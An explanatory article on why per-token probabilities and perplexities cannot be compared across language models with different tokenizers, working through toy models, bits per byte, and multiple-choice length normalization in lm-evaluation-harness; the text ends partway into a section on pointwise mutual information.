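# Comparing Token Probabilities Across Language Models with Different Tokenizers

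## What does a language model assign probabilities to?

A language model is a program that takes the beginning of a text and assigns a probability to each token that could come next. A token is a unit of text, often a word or part of a word, that the model processes and predicts as a single symbol. The model's vocabulary is the fixed set of tokens it can predict, and its tokenizer is the procedure that converts text into those tokens and back. Each developer chooses a different vocabulary before training starts, so two models given the same sentence may predict different tokens, and a different number of them. Anyone comparing the two models' probabilities, for instance to see which one has learned a fact better, first has to work out what each number is a probability of.

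### Tokens, vocabularies and byte-pair encoding

Tokens used to be words, but developers still had to decide how to divide text into words. Mielke, Alyafeai and colleagues (2021) point out in *Between words and characters*, a history of tokenization, that "don't" can stay whole, split into three pieces at the apostrophe, or split into "do" and "n't". A model with a fixed word list can predict only the words on the list, so developers replaced all other words, such as rare or new ones, with a placeholder for "unknown". A surname missing from the list therefore had no probability of its own. Many older tokenizers also altered the text, for instance by merging different kinds of white space. A model trained on the altered text assigns its probability to a string that could stand for many originals, which, as Mielke and colleagues note, inflates the estimate for any one of them.

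At the other extreme, a model can read text as bytes, the units in which computers store it. In the common UTF-8 encoding, most English characters take one byte and many others take several. A vocabulary of the 256 possible bytes can represent any text, but it makes sequences longer. *One Byte, One Token* (2026), which describes converting the open model Qwen3.8-27B to bytes, reports that they become about four times longer.

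Most current models sit between these extremes and use byte-pair encoding. The method began as a way to compress data, and *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (2015) adapted it to language. It starts from the smallest symbols, counts every pair of neighbours in a training text, merges the most frequent pair into a new symbol, and repeats. Take a training text that consists of the single word "papa":

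| Stage | "papa" as tokens | Pairs of neighbours | Vocabulary size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | p, a, p, a | p+a twice, a+p once | 256 |
| After the first merge | pa, pa | pa+pa once | 257 |
| After the second merge | papa | none | 258 |

Real training does the same over a large corpus until the vocabulary reaches a size the developer chose. The final vocabulary is the starting symbols plus one token per merge. To encode a new word, the tokenizer splits it into starting symbols and applies the learned merges in order of priority until none fits. With the two merges above, "papal" becomes "papa" + "l", and "pap" becomes "pa" + "p".

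The order of the merges also means that a large vocabulary contains the smaller ones. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes training one vocabulary of 200,000 tokens and cutting it back by merge rank to get smaller versions for comparison, which tokenize text exactly as if each had been trained separately. In the toy case, removing the last merge splits "papa" into two tokens instead of one.

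The 2015 version started from characters. Radford, Wu and colleagues started from bytes in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-2, because covering every Unicode character would have required a base vocabulary of over 130,000 symbols before any merges. They found that plain merging wasted vocabulary entries on variants such as "dog.", "dog!" and "dog?", so they blocked merges between different kinds of characters, with an exception for spaces. Because of that exception, a token in GPT-2 and many later models often includes the space before its word. Starting from bytes also means that GPT-2 can assign a probability to any Unicode string without a placeholder for unknown text.

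GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens. Later vocabularies are mostly larger, though *Solar Open Technical Report* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) lists only 32,768 for Mistral Large 2, compared with 196,608 for its own model. Meta's Llama 3 has 128,000, which *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes as 100,000 tokens from an existing tokenizer plus 28,000 for languages other than English. Among 2026 models, Trinity Large has 200,000 tokens, and Google DeepMind's model card *Gemma 4 31B* gives 262,000 for all five sizes of Gemma 4. Qwen lists 248,320 entries for Qwen3.8-27B, but this figure is padded, so some entries may not stand for any token. The number assigned to a token has no meaning outside its own model, so token 5 in one vocabulary is unrelated to token 5 in another. *Large Language Models* (2026), a mathematical introduction, simply relabels the tokens 1, 2, 3 and so on.

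The usual rule of thumb, which *The Life of a Token* (2026) repeats, is that a token covers about four characters of English, or three quarters of a word. Measured averages vary. On a sample of English data, Llama 2 averaged 3.17 characters per token and Llama 3 averaged 3.94, so a similar passage of 1,000 characters would be about 315 tokens in Llama 2 and about 254 in Llama 3. Qwen3.8-27B averages 4.35 bytes per token in English and 3.84 in Chinese. Merge rules also affect how much text a token covers. The Trinity developers tried a tokenizer that can merge across spaces, which produced about 29% fewer tokens on English text, but they dropped it because they saw no matching gain in the model's performance at the scale of their experiments.

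### From next-token probabilities to the probability of a text

The last layer of a language model holds one row of numbers for each entry in the vocabulary. In Qwen3.8-27B that makes 248,320 rows of 5,120 numbers, about 1.27 billion parameters. At each position, the network condenses the text so far into 5,120 numbers and combines them with each row to get one score per entry. It then exponentiates the scores and divides each by their total to get the next-token probabilities, which are positive and add up to 1. A token's probability can therefore rise only if the combined probability of the other tokens in the same vocabulary falls. A word that is not an entry has no next-token probability of its own and can get a probability only as a sequence of tokens.

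The chain rule of probability supplies that step. The probability of a sequence is the probability of its first token, times the probability of the second given the first, and so on to the end:

p(t₁, t₂, …, tₙ) = p(t₁) × p(t₂ | t₁) × … × p(tₙ | t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

This formula is exact, because any distribution over sequences factors this way. The model computes the factors one at a time, in the order of the text.

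Suppose a tokenizer splits " Canberra", with its leading space, into " Can" and "berra". Suppose also that after "The capital of Australia is", a model gives " Can" a probability of 1/8 and, after " Can" is added, gives "berra" a probability of 1/2. The probability of the pair is then 1/8 × 1/2 = 1/16.

Products like this shrink fast. A hundred tokens at 1/4 each have a joint probability of about 6 × 10⁻⁶¹, which is too small for a computer to store as an ordinary 32-bit number. Researchers therefore work with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum, and flip the sign so that the result is positive. With logarithms to base 2, the unit is the bit. The token " Can" scores 3 bits, "berra" scores 1, and the pair scores 4, the same as guessing four coin tosses in a row. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, and the same pair scores about 2.77 nats. One bit is about 0.69 nats. Changing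 the base multiplies every score by the same constant, so it changes no ranking, as *Tokenizer Myths and Where to Find Them* (Schaeffer and Koyejo, 2026) notes.

The negative log probability of a text tends to grow with its length, so people usually divide it by the number of tokens to get the per-token loss. Here, 4 bits over 2 tokens gives 2 bits per token, or about 1.39 nats. Perplexity is the exponential of this loss, which is 2² = 4 using bits or e^1.39 ≈ 4 using nats. A model that spread its probability evenly over four tokens at every step, including the correct one, would have a perplexity of 4. Lower is better on both measures, but both depend on the token count, so they compare models fairly only when the models share a tokenizer.

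Log probability can be averaged over units other than tokens. Radford and colleagues divided GPT-2's log probability for a whole dataset by the number of the dataset's own units, usually characters, bytes or words. On the Penn Treebank, a standard corpus, they report perplexities of 65.85 for the smallest version of GPT-2 and 35.76 for the largest, and neither is per GPT-2 token. A reader has to check which unit each paper uses before comparing their perplexities.

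### Canonical and noncanonical tokenizations

A tokenizer is deterministic, so the same string always gives the same tokens. But several token sequences from its vocabulary can spell the same string. With the 258 entries of the toy example, five sequences spell "papa": the single token "papa", "pa" + "pa", "pa" + "p" + "a", "p" + "a" + "pa", and "p" + "a" + "p" + "a".

In *Where is the signal in tokenization space?*, Geh, Zhang and colleagues (2024) give the example of the word "Tokens", which Llama 2's tokenizer encodes as "Tok" + "ens". The vocabulary also contains "en" and "s", so "Tok" + "en" + "s" is a different token sequence that spells the same word. The sequence the tokenizer produces is the canonical tokenization, and every other sequence that spells the string is noncanonical. Geh and colleagues count 52 tokenizations of "Tokens" under Llama 2's vocabulary and more than 10²⁶⁷ of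 their paper's abstract.

Noncanonical sequences have probabilities too. After "Tok", the model assigns some probability to every token in its vocabulary, including both "ens" and "en". Training makes noncanonical sequences less likely, because the tokenizer normally converts the training text only into canonical sequences. Some developers skip merges at random during training, a method called BPE dropout, to show the model several tokenizations of the same word. Geh and colleagues expect models trained this way to put more probability on noncanonical sequences.

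The "probability of a string" reported in a paper is nearly always the canonical probability, which is the chain-rule product for the canonical tokenization alone. Strictly, the probability of a string is the sum of the probabilities of all its tokenizations, though the canonical one usually accounts for nearly all of that sum.

### Reading probabilities as a sign of knowledge

A model that predicts the next token well in ordinary text has to pick up some of what the text is about. "The capital of Australia is" has a few likely continuations for anyone who knows the answer and many more for anyone who does not. This makes a fact-completion prompt a cheap test. The experimenter feeds in the prompt, appends the answer, and adds up the log probabilities of the answer's tokens only:

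log p(answer | prompt) = the sum, over the tokens of the answer, of log p(token | prompt and earlier answer tokens)

The tokens of the prompt serve as context, and their probabilities don't count toward the answer's score. The test uses only the model's output probabilities, so it works on models with different architectures. Geh and colleagues, for example, scored answers in this general way on two transformers, Gemma-2B and Llama2-7B, and on Mamba-130M, which is not a transformer.

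One way to use the result is to compare answers within a model. If " Canberra" gets a higher probability than " Sydney", the model counts as right. Radford and colleagues tested GPT-2 this way on the Children's Book Test, which gives ten candidates for a missing word in a sentence. For each candidate, they computed the probability of the word and the rest of the sentence after it, then chose the candidate with the highest probability. The largest GPT-2 scored 93.3% on common nouns and 89.1% on names.

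Today's multiple-choice benchmarks use the same idea. Schaeffer and Koyejo describe how lm-evaluation-harness, a widely used scoring program, appends each option to the question and computes the option's log probability. For a science question about the equipment that keeps mold spores out of the lungs, the prompt can list the options, and the program then scores their letters, such as " B". The prompt can also omit the options, in which case the program scores the full text of each answer, such as " breathing mask". Both versions test the same knowledge, but the scored string is 2 bytes long in the first and 15 in the second.

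The other way is to interpret the size of the probability itself, and then the wording of the prompt matters. On LAMBADA, a test in which the model has to supply the last word of a passage, GPT-2 raised the accuracy of language models from 19% to 52.66%, still below the 59.23% reached by a system restricted to words from the passage. Radford and colleagues found that most of GPT-2's wrong predictions were sensible continuations that did not end the sentence. A crude filter against common function words raised accuracy to 63.24% without changing the model. The Australian prompt has the same weakness because " a" and " located" can both follow it in a true sentence, and any probability the model assigns to them is unavailable for " Canberra".

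A single model uses the same vocabulary for " Canberra" and " Sydney". Two models can have different vocabularies, so " Canberra" may be a single token in one and two or three tokens in the other.

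## Why can't per-token probabilities be compared across vocabularies?

Two hypothetical models, A and B, differ only in their vocabularies. After the prompt "The capital of Australia is", each continuation has the same probability under A as under B, so text sampled from one looks just like text sampled from the other. A has a single token for each of five cities. B has single tokens for " Sydney" and " Melbourne" but splits each of the other three names into " Can" and a second token.

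| Continuation | Probability in both models | Tokens in A | Tokens in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| " Sydney" | 0.35 | " Sydney" | " Sydney" |
| " Canberra" | 0.30 | " Canberra" | " Can" + "berra" |
| " Melbourne" | 0.15 | " Melbourne" | " Melbourne" |
| " Canterbury" | 0.12 | " Canterbury" | " Can" + "terbury" |
| " Canning" | 0.08 | " Canning" | " Can" + "ning" |

To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume that these five are the only continuations and that noncanonical tokenizations have zero probability. B must then give " Can" a probability of 0.30 + 0.12 + 0.08 = 0.50. After " Can", it gives "berra" a probability of 0.30 / 0.50 = 0.60.

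The first token of the right answer has probability 0.30 under A and 0.50 under B. The answer's perplexity per token is 1/0.30 ≈ 3.33 under A and √(1/0.30) ≈ 1.83 under B. B looks more accurate on both measures, even though the two models assign the same probability to every string and both give Sydney a higher probability than the right answer.

These gaps can arise in three ways. The models distribute probability over different sets of tokens at each step, they break the same string's probability into different numbers of factors, and when an answer is split into several tokens, the first token's probability also includes that of other strings that begin the same way.

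### Different alternatives at each step

The vocabulary determines which alternatives a token competes with. In A, " Canberra" competes with four other cities. In B, "berra" competes only with "terbury" and "ning", because it follows " Can". The 0.30 and the 0.60 are therefore probabilities over different sets of alternatives.

Schaeffer and Koyejo isolate the effect of the vocabulary with a uniform model, which gives each of the V tokens in its vocabulary a probability of 1/V. It stands for a model that has learned nothing, and they note that networks initialized by current methods start out close to it. Every token costs −log(1/V) = log V, so a text of N tokens costs N × log V, and

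per-token loss = (N × log V) / N = log V

The text has dropped out of the formula. The loss is the same for a novel, a page of code or a string of random bytes, and it depends only on the size of the vocabulary. For some of the vocabularies described earlier, it comes to:

| Vocabulary | Entries | Loss of a uniform model, bits per token | Nats per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bytes | 256 | 8.00 | 5.55 |
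| Mistral Large 2 | 32,768 | 15.00 | 10.40 |
| GPT-2 | 50,257 | 15.62 | 10.82 |
| Llama 3 | 128,000 | 16.97 | 11.76 |
| Gemma 4 | 262,000 | 18.00 | 12.48 |

Before training, the model with the smallest vocabulary therefore has the lowest loss per token. A byte-level model starts 10 bits per token lower than a model with Gemma 4's vocabulary. Training runs with different vocabulary sizes start from different losses, so a chart that plots both curves on one axis makes the run with the smaller vocabulary look better at the start.

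A larger vocabulary usually raises a trained model's per-token loss because its tokens are longer on average, so each prediction has to determine more text. A has to pick Canberra out of five cities in one step, while B does it in two easier steps. *Probabilistic Predictions of People Perusing* (2020), a study of language models as predictors of human reading, gives the usual explanation that the average probability of the right word falls because the model has more words to choose from. For trained models, this explanation is incomplete. If A's developers added 100,000 entries that never occur in any text, the uniform model's loss would rise, but a trained model would learn to give the new entries almost no probability, and its loss would barely change.

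A vocabulary can also lower perplexity by leaving hard words out. Bagdasaryan, Song and colleagues (2022) describe this problem for models with a fixed word list in *Training a Tokenizer for Free with Private Federated Learning*. Evaluators often skip words that are not on the list, which favours the model with more missing words. If "Canberra" is missing, they score the model on "The capital of Australia is" but not on the one word that tests the fact. Bagdasaryan and colleagues add that skipping the same words for a subword model puts that model at a disadvantage. Vocabularies built from bytes, like GPT-2's, avoid the problem.

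### Different numbers of factors

Both models assign the string " Canberra" a probability of 0.30, which is −log₂ 0.30 ≈ 1.74 bits. Model A encodes the string as one token, so it averages 1.74 bits per token. Model B splits it into " Can" (1.00 bit) and "berra" (0.74 bits), so it averages 0.87 bits per token. Halving the average takes the square root of the perplexity, so B's per-token perplexity is 1.83, compared with 3.33 for A.

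This gap doesn't depend on how B's total bits are split between its two tokens. Suppose B gave " Can" a probability of only 0.30 and then "berra" a probability of 1, with the other 0.20 going to cities that start differently. The first-token probabilities would now agree, at 0.30 in both models, but B's perplexity per token would still be 1.83, because the total is still 1.74 bits over two tokens.

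The same thing happens over longer texts. If two models give a text the same probability, their per-token losses are inversely proportional to their token counts, so the one whose tokenizer produces more tokens has the lower loss. The earlier passage of 1,000 characters is 315 tokens in Llama 2's vocabulary and 254 in Llama 3's. If two models, one with each vocabulary, both encode it in 1,000 bits, their losses are 3.17 and 3.94 bits per token, and their perplexities are about 9.0 and 15.3. The models predict the passage equally well, but a reader who saw only the perplexities would conclude that the first was far better.

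Real models rarely agree this closely, so the token count and the quality of the predictions change together. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) notes that both the number of tokens per document and the average difficulty of predicting the next token vary with the tokenizer. Much of the variation in difficulty comes from tokens that are almost certain given the preceding text, such as "run" after "in the long". A tokenizer that splits "in the long run" into four words includes this easy prediction in the average, while one that merges the phrase into a single token leaves it out.

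The difference in token size is most extreme between character-level and word-level models. The Gradient's *Evaluation Metrics for Language Modeling* warns that a character-level model can have a much lower perplexity than a word-level model without being better. Suppose a character model has a perplexity of 2.5 per character and a word model has a perplexity of 100 per word. If a word and its space average six characters, the character model's perplexity per word is about 2.5⁶ ≈ 244, so the word model is the better predictor.

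*Ask a Local* (2025) detects hallucinations by running several specialized models on the same text and checking where their perplexities diverge, so it has to compare models with different tokenizers. Averaging over tokens would favour models that split words more, because the second part of a word is easier to predict once the model has the first. To try to avoid this bias, the method groups the tokens of each word and keeps the highest perplexity among them.

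In the Canberra example, this rule narrows the gap but doesn't close it. A's only token has a perplexity of 3.33. B's two tokens have perplexities of 1/0.50 = 2.00 and 1/0.60 ≈ 1.67, so the maximum is 2.00. The maximum equals the right value only when every other piece of the word has a probability of 1, as "berra" did in the variant. Multiplying the two token perplexities gives 3.33 in every case, because the product is the inverse of the whole word's probability.

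### Probability shared with other strings

B gives its first token, " Can", a probability of 0.50 because that token stands for every continuation that begins with it. Canterbury and Canning account for the 0.20 above A's 0.30. The number of tokens can't explain the gap, because comparing only the first tokens involves no averaging.

The first token's probability can therefore stay the same even when the probabilities of the full words change greatly. Suppose B moved almost all of Canberra's probability to Canterbury, so that " Canberra" had 0.01 and " Canterbury" had 0.41. " Can" would still have a probability of 0.50. An experimenter looking only at that number could not distinguish a model that favours Canberra from one that assigns it almost no probability.

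Shorter tokens make this worse. For a model that reads bytes, the first token of " Canberra" is the space. All five continuations start with a space, so the first-token probability is 1 for every answer, right or wrong.

Asking for answers that are a single token in every vocabulary under comparison reduces the problem. Option letters usually qualify. In the English tokenizers that Schaeffer and Koyejo trained, the labels " A" to " D" were all single tokens once the vocabulary reached 413 entries, far fewer than any current model has. When each answer is one token, its score doesn't require averaging across tokens and can't leave out part of the answer.

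Even then, the same token can cover different strings in two models. Take a vocabulary with the token " New York" and one without it. In the second, the probability of " New" includes every continuation about New York. In the first, most of those continuations start with " New York" instead, and " New" covers only what is left, such as " New Zealand". The spelling of the token is the same, but the event it stands for is not. (Whether the answer's token includes a leading space also depends on how the prompt ends.)

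### Ranks, entropies and KL divergence

Researchers sometimes avoid raw probabilities and compare the shape of the next-token distribution instead. These measures inherit the same problems, since they start from the same lists of tokens:

| Measure, at the first token after the prompt | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Most probable token | " Sydney" (0.35) | " Can" (0.50) |
| Rank of the right answer's first token | 2 | 1 |
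| Combined probability of the top two tokens | 0.65 | 0.85 |
| Entropy | 2.12 bits | 1.44 bits |

Ranks ignore the size of the probabilities, but they still depend on how the vocabulary groups the alternatives. Canberra is the second most probable city in both models, yet its first token ranks first in B only because Canterbury and Canning share that token. Lists of the top k tokens have the same problem. A's top two tokens are complete city names, while B's list includes a fragment that could begin any of these three names.

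This affects what the models write as well as how they score. Many tests use greedy decoding, in which the model generates an answer by taking the most probable token at every step. A outputs " Sydney" and B outputs " Can", then "berra", so only B is marked correct, even though both models assign " Sydney" a higher probability than " Canberra" as a whole string. If the experimenter instead sampled answers according to their probabilities, each model would output Canberra in 30% of runs.

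Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is. It is the average of −log₂ p over the outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. B's entropy is lower than A's because B's next token can leave part of the word undetermined, not because B is more confident. Half the time that token is " Can", which has three possible endings, and the distribution over those endings has an entropy of 1.36 bits. Adding half of 1.36 to B's 1.44 gives 2.12 bits, the same as A's entropy.

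KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another, has a more basic problem. For distributions P and Q, it is

D(P‖Q) = the sum, over all outcomes x, of P(x) × log(P(x) / Q(x))

Each term in the sum needs the probability of the same outcome under both distributions. A's first step includes the outcome " Canberra" and B's does not, so the sum is undefined until someone specifies a shared set of outcomes. A program that pairs the entries by index will still return a meaningless value.

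Pairing tokens by their spelling can fail badly, even though it looks more sensible. Suppose A's tokenizer built " Canberra" by merging " Can" with "berra", so that " Can" is an entry in both vocabularies. B gives " Can" a probability of 0.50, but A gives it 0 because A's tokenizer never leaves " Can" on its own in any of the five names. The term for this token in D(B‖A) is 0.50 × log(0.50/0), which is infinite. A real network gives every token some probability, but the term would still be about 4.5 bits if A gave " Can" 0.001. The divergence over the five city names, which are a shared set of outcomes, is 0.

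### From Jelinek to Mielke's rule

Frederick Jelinek and three colleagues introduced perplexity in 1977 for speech recognition, where models predicted words from a list. *Paloma* (2023), a benchmark of how well language models fit text from many sources, credits Jelinek (1998) with the point that perplexity per token isn't comparable between models with different vocabularies. It cites a 2019 post by Sabrina Mielke for extending this point to different tokenizers.

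In the thread *compute perplexity* on the mailing list for SRILM, a toolkit for building language models, a user wanted to compare a baseline model with one adapted to new material. Training both on the combined vocabulary would have made their perplexities comparable, but the user objected that the baseline would no longer be a proper baseline. The person who replied agreed. The added words were a key part of the adaptation, so giving both models the same vocabulary would have removed some of what the user wanted to measure.

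Another thread on the list, *OOV calculations*, contains a different proposal for comparing two models that divided the same data into different numbers of tokens, which is to use the log probability of the whole dataset instead of the average per token.

Mielke turned this idea into a general rule in her post *Can you compare perplexity across different segmentations?* As Schaeffer and Koyejo summarize the rule, perplexities per token can't be compared across segmentations, but a metric can be if its denominator doesn't depend on the segmentation. Every such score has the form L/D, where L is the total negative log probability of the text and D is a count. If two models give the text the same probability, L is the same for both. If D depends only on the text, the scores are then equal. Schaeffer and Koyejo call this property "same predictions, same score". Dividing by the number of tokens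 breaks it because that number also depends on the tokenizer.

" Canberra" has nine characters including the space, so A and B both score 1.74/9 ≈ 0.19 bits per character. Per word, they both score 1.74 bits. Bagdasaryan and colleagues divide by words, and bits per byte divides by bytes. *Neural Polysynthetic Language Modelling* (2020) divides by characters and calls the choice arbitrary. It is arbitrary for ranking models, because switching between these units multiplies every model's loss on a given text by the same constant.

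That study also shows how much the denominator matters. The researchers trained models on the New Testament in six languages, using characters, two sizes of byte-pair vocabulary, and Morfessor, a program that splits words into meaningful parts. The character model had the lowest perplexity per character in three languages, and the Morfessor model had the lowest in the other three. In English, the character model scored 2.56 and the Morfessor model 2.40. If Morfessor tokens average at least two characters, that model's English perplexity per token would be at least 2.40² ≈ 5.8, and a per-token comparison would make the character model look much better.

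*Block-Recurrent Transformers* (2022) disputes that a shared denominator is enough. It treats the tokenizer and vocabulary as part of the model, and argues that even scores per word or per character are valid only between models that share both. Its concern is with judging improvements to a network's design. If a new design comes with a new vocabulary, a better score per word could be due to either one. That is a fair objection to crediting the design, but it doesn't undermine Mielke's rule, which makes it possible to compare how well two complete systems, each a network with its tokenizer, predict a text, without identifying which part made the difference.

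Paloma similarly treats using one vocabulary for all experiments as the most rigorous solution, and it trains its six baseline models with the vocabulary of an existing model, GPT-NeoX-20B. For models that already have different vocabularies, it uses bits per byte instead.

A shared vocabulary also allows comparisons that no choice of denominator makes possible. Paloma compared two Pythia models, with about one billion and seven billion parameters, one vocabulary entry at a time. The larger model had lower perplexity in every domain tested, but the smaller one was better, on average, at predicting between 8.5% and 32.1% of the entries, depending on the source of the text. This comparison works because each entry stands for the same event in both Pythia models, whereas " Can" stands for different events in A and B.

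## What does scoring the whole string fix, and what does dividing by its length change?

Unlike the two Pythia models, most pairs of models don't share a vocabulary, but any two models can score the same string. The experimenter multiplies the probabilities of all the answer's tokens instead of using only the first or taking an average. Model A gives " Canberra" a probability of 0.30 as a single token. Model B gives " Can" 0.50 and then "berra" 0.60, for a product of 0.30. Both results are the probability that the text after the prompt spells " Canberra", so they are equal whenever the models' predictions agree.

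The product also reflects changes in probability after the first token. In the variant where B shifts almost all of Canberra's probability to Canterbury, the probability of " Can" stays at 0.50, but that of "berra" falls to 0.02 and the product falls to 0.01. For a real model, the product is the canonical probability.

### Computing the score of an answer

*Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* describes how lm-evaluation-harness scores a whole answer. The program appends the answer to the prompt, drops the final token because the model doesn't have to predict anything after it, and runs the model once. The output has one row per position, with a score for every token in the vocabulary. For an answer of m tokens, the program takes the last m rows, converts the scores to log probabilities and adds up those of the answer's tokens, one from each row.

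A question with four options takes at most four runs. Single-token options don't need their own runs, because the row after the prompt already covers every token in the vocabulary. In model B, the run for " Canberra" therefore also gives the scores for " Sydney" and " Melbourne".

The harness sends strings to a model and gets log probabilities back, so it treats the network and its tokenizer as one system. It tokenizes the prompt and answer separately and joins the results, which can produce a sequence that the tokenizer would not have produced for the joined text. If the prompt ended with a space and the answer were "Canberra" without one, the model would get a split that was rare in its training data. The harness avoids most such cases by moving the space to the front of the answer, which becomes " Canberra".

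The method also needs log probabilities for tokens that the experimenter chooses. Many commercial interfaces don't return them, so evaluators who use those interfaces have to judge generated text instead.

### Bits per byte, bits per character and word perplexity

Bits per byte divides the total cost of a text in bits, L, by its number of bytes, B. With N for the number of tokens,

BPB = L / B = (N / B) × (L / N) = tokens per byte × bits per token

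The last factor is the per-token loss in bits, which is log₂ of the perplexity. A loss in nats has to be divided by ln 2 ≈ 0.693 first. Anyone who has a model's perplexity and token count on a text can therefore convert between perplexity and bits per byte without running the model again. For the earlier passage of 1,000 characters, if each is one byte, the formula gives 0.315 × 3.17 ≈ 1.00 bits per byte with Llama 2's tokenizer and 0.254 × 3.94 ≈ 1.00 with Llama 3's.

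Bits per character has the same form, with the number of characters, C, in place of the number of bytes. In *Bits-per-character and its relation to perplexity* (2024), Thomas Bauwens derives it by starting with the probability of each character given the characters before it, then grouping the characters into tokens. He has to assume that a token's probability equals the product of its characters' probabilities, which is true only if the model ignores all other ways of splitting the text.

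Word-level perplexity divides by the number of words, W, and then undoes the logarithm. The harness counts words by splitting the text at whitespace.

| Score | Formula | " Canberra" in A | " Canberra" in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-token loss | L / N | 1.74 | 0.87 |
| Bits per byte | L / B | 0.193 | 0.193 |
| Bits per character | L / C | 0.193 | 0.193 |
| Word-level perplexity | 2^(L / W) | 3.33 | 3.33 |

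Any other count works too, provided it is the same for every model. Taylor and McCoy use the number of tokens that Llama 3's tokenizer produces, and call the result the Weighted Perplexity Benchmark. They ran 18 open models on WikiText-2, a standard collection of Wikipedia text, and spread each model's total loss over Llama 3's 288,768 tokens. Four of the models show what the conversion does:

| Model | Tokens | Perplexity per own token | Perplexity per Llama 3 token |
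|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 288,768 | 10.195 | 10.195 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 299,008 | 9.802 | 10.628 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 294,912 | 4.740 | 4.899 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 328,704 | 4.104 | 4.989 |

Mixtral's tokenizer cuts the text into 13.8% more tokens than Llama 3's, and the conversion raises Mixtral's perplexity by 21.6%. Mixtral drops from ahead of Gemma 3 27B to just behind it, and Qwen 2.5 1.5B drops behind Llama 3.2 1B. Two other neighbouring pairs in the ranking of 18 also swap places, and the rest keep their order. So for English text and tokenizers this similar, the unit matters mostly when models are already close. The new order of the close pairs isn't certain. Mixtral and Gemma, for example, end up less than 2% apart on one dataset, with all models compressed to 8-bit numbers.

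A score over many texts requires one more decision, because the evaluator can divide the total bits by the total bytes or average the separate rates. The harness does both. According to lm-evaluation-harness' *Metrics*, the documentation of its scores, `bits_per_byte` for documents uses the totals, while `bpb` for correct answers computes a rate for each answer and then takes the mean. The two can rank models differently. Suppose one answer is " Canberra" (9 bytes) and another is " Australian Capital Territory" (29 bytes):

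| | " Canberra" | " Australian Capital Territory" | Total bits / total bytes | Mean of the two rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model C | 2 bits | 6 bits | 0.211 | 0.215 |
| Model D | 3 bits | 4 bits | 0.184 | 0.236 |

Model D is better on the totals and model C is better on the mean, because the mean weights a bit in a short answer more than three times as heavily as a bit in the long one. Switching from bytes to characters or words can also change how the models rank on a mean of rates, but not on totals.

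### Choosing between answers of different lengths

In a multiple-choice question, one model scores several strings, and each has its own length. All five cities from the Canberra example, scored in three ways, show the effect:

| Answer | Total bits, A and B | Bits per token, A | Bits per token, B | Bits per byte, A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| " Sydney" | 1.51 | 1.51 | 1.51 | 0.216 |
| " Canberra" | 1.74 | 1.74 | 0.87 | 0.193 |
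| " Melbourne" | 2.74 | 2.74 | 2.74 | 0.274 |
| " Canterbury" | 3.06 | 3.06 | 1.53 | 0.278 |
| " Canning" | 3.64 | 3.64 | 1.82 | 0.455 |
| Lowest cost | " Sydney" | " Sydney" | " Canberra" | " Canberra" |

Without normalization, " Sydney" scores highest in both models. When scores are divided by the number of tokens, the models disagree even though their probabilities for each string are identical, and B gets credit for a correct answer only because its tokenizer splits " Canberra". When scores are divided by the number of bytes instead, " Canberra" scores highest in both models.

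The byte score happens to give the right answer here because it favors longer strings, not because it captures knowledge that the total missed. If the question had been about Australia's largest city and the models had given the same five probabilities, " Sydney" would be right and would have the highest total, but " Canberra" would still have the highest byte score. With " Sydney" at 0.35, " Canberra" has the higher byte score whenever its probability exceeds 0.35^(9/7) ≈ 0.26, whatever the question is.

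Dividing by bytes therefore removes the disagreement between tokenizers but adds a length bias. The unnormalized score also has a length bias, because each further token multiplies the probability by a number no greater than 1, so long answers tend to score lower. (They also tend to have more alternative wordings, which take some of the probability.) The unnormalized score is still easy to interpret, though, since a model that gives " Sydney" 0.35 will write it in 35% of samples. The byte rates can't be interpreted this way. Converted back to probabilities, the five rates are 0.87, 0.86, 0.83, 0.82 and 0.73, which add up to about 4.1.

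### acc, acc_norm and the bias they leave

lm-evaluation-harness reports both choices. Its `acc` is the share of questions on which the correct option has the highest total log probability, and its `acc_norm` is the share on which the correct option has the highest log probability per unit of length. EleutherAI's *multiple choice normalization*, a post by the research group behind the program, explains that the group left out a per-token version because it wants every task to be independent of tokenization. OpenAI's GPT-3 evaluations did use the per-token average for most tasks.

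EleutherAI's post and *Lessons from the Trenches* both define `acc_norm` using length in bytes, but the code in the documentation divides by characters and offers the byte version separately as `acc_bytes`. The two lengths are identical for plain English options but can differ when some options contain accented letters or a second script. A reported `acc_norm` on a benchmark with such options is therefore hard to reproduce without the exact code.

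Dividing by length matters more when the answer options differ more in length. *Evalita-LLM* (2025), a benchmark for Italian, found significant differences between `acc` and `acc_norm` on two tasks that mix short and long answers, and none where the answers had comparable lengths. *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (2025) plotted log likelihood against text length on HellaSwag, which asks a model to pick the most plausible continuation of a short description. Longer texts had lower total log likelihoods, but dividing by bytes did not remove the correlation with length.

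Division can't remove it in general, because an answer's negative log probability doesn't rise in proportion to its length. Much of the uncertainty is often in the first few bytes. Suppose the question's author writes the third option as " Melbourne, Victoria", and both models give ", Victoria" a probability of 1/2 after " Melbourne". The longer string has a probability of only 0.075, a quarter of Canberra's. But its negative log probability is 3.74 bits over 20 bytes, or 0.187 bits per byte, so the extra words improve its score enough to beat Canberra's 0.193.

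Oostermeijer (2026), in *Accuracy and Normalized Accuracy under Length Bias*, reports that dividing by length frequently over-corrects on real benchmarks, leaving a bias toward longer answers. He proposes Bayesian accuracy, which specifies a prior over answer lengths and computes the posterior probability of each option. This removes the part of the score that changes linearly with length, though nonlinear effects can remain. The method needs no further runs of the model, and in his tests it had consistently less length bias than either standard score.

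Another remedy compares each answer with itself. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) subtracts the log probability that the answer has without the question:

PMI(answer) = log p(answer | question) − log p(answer)

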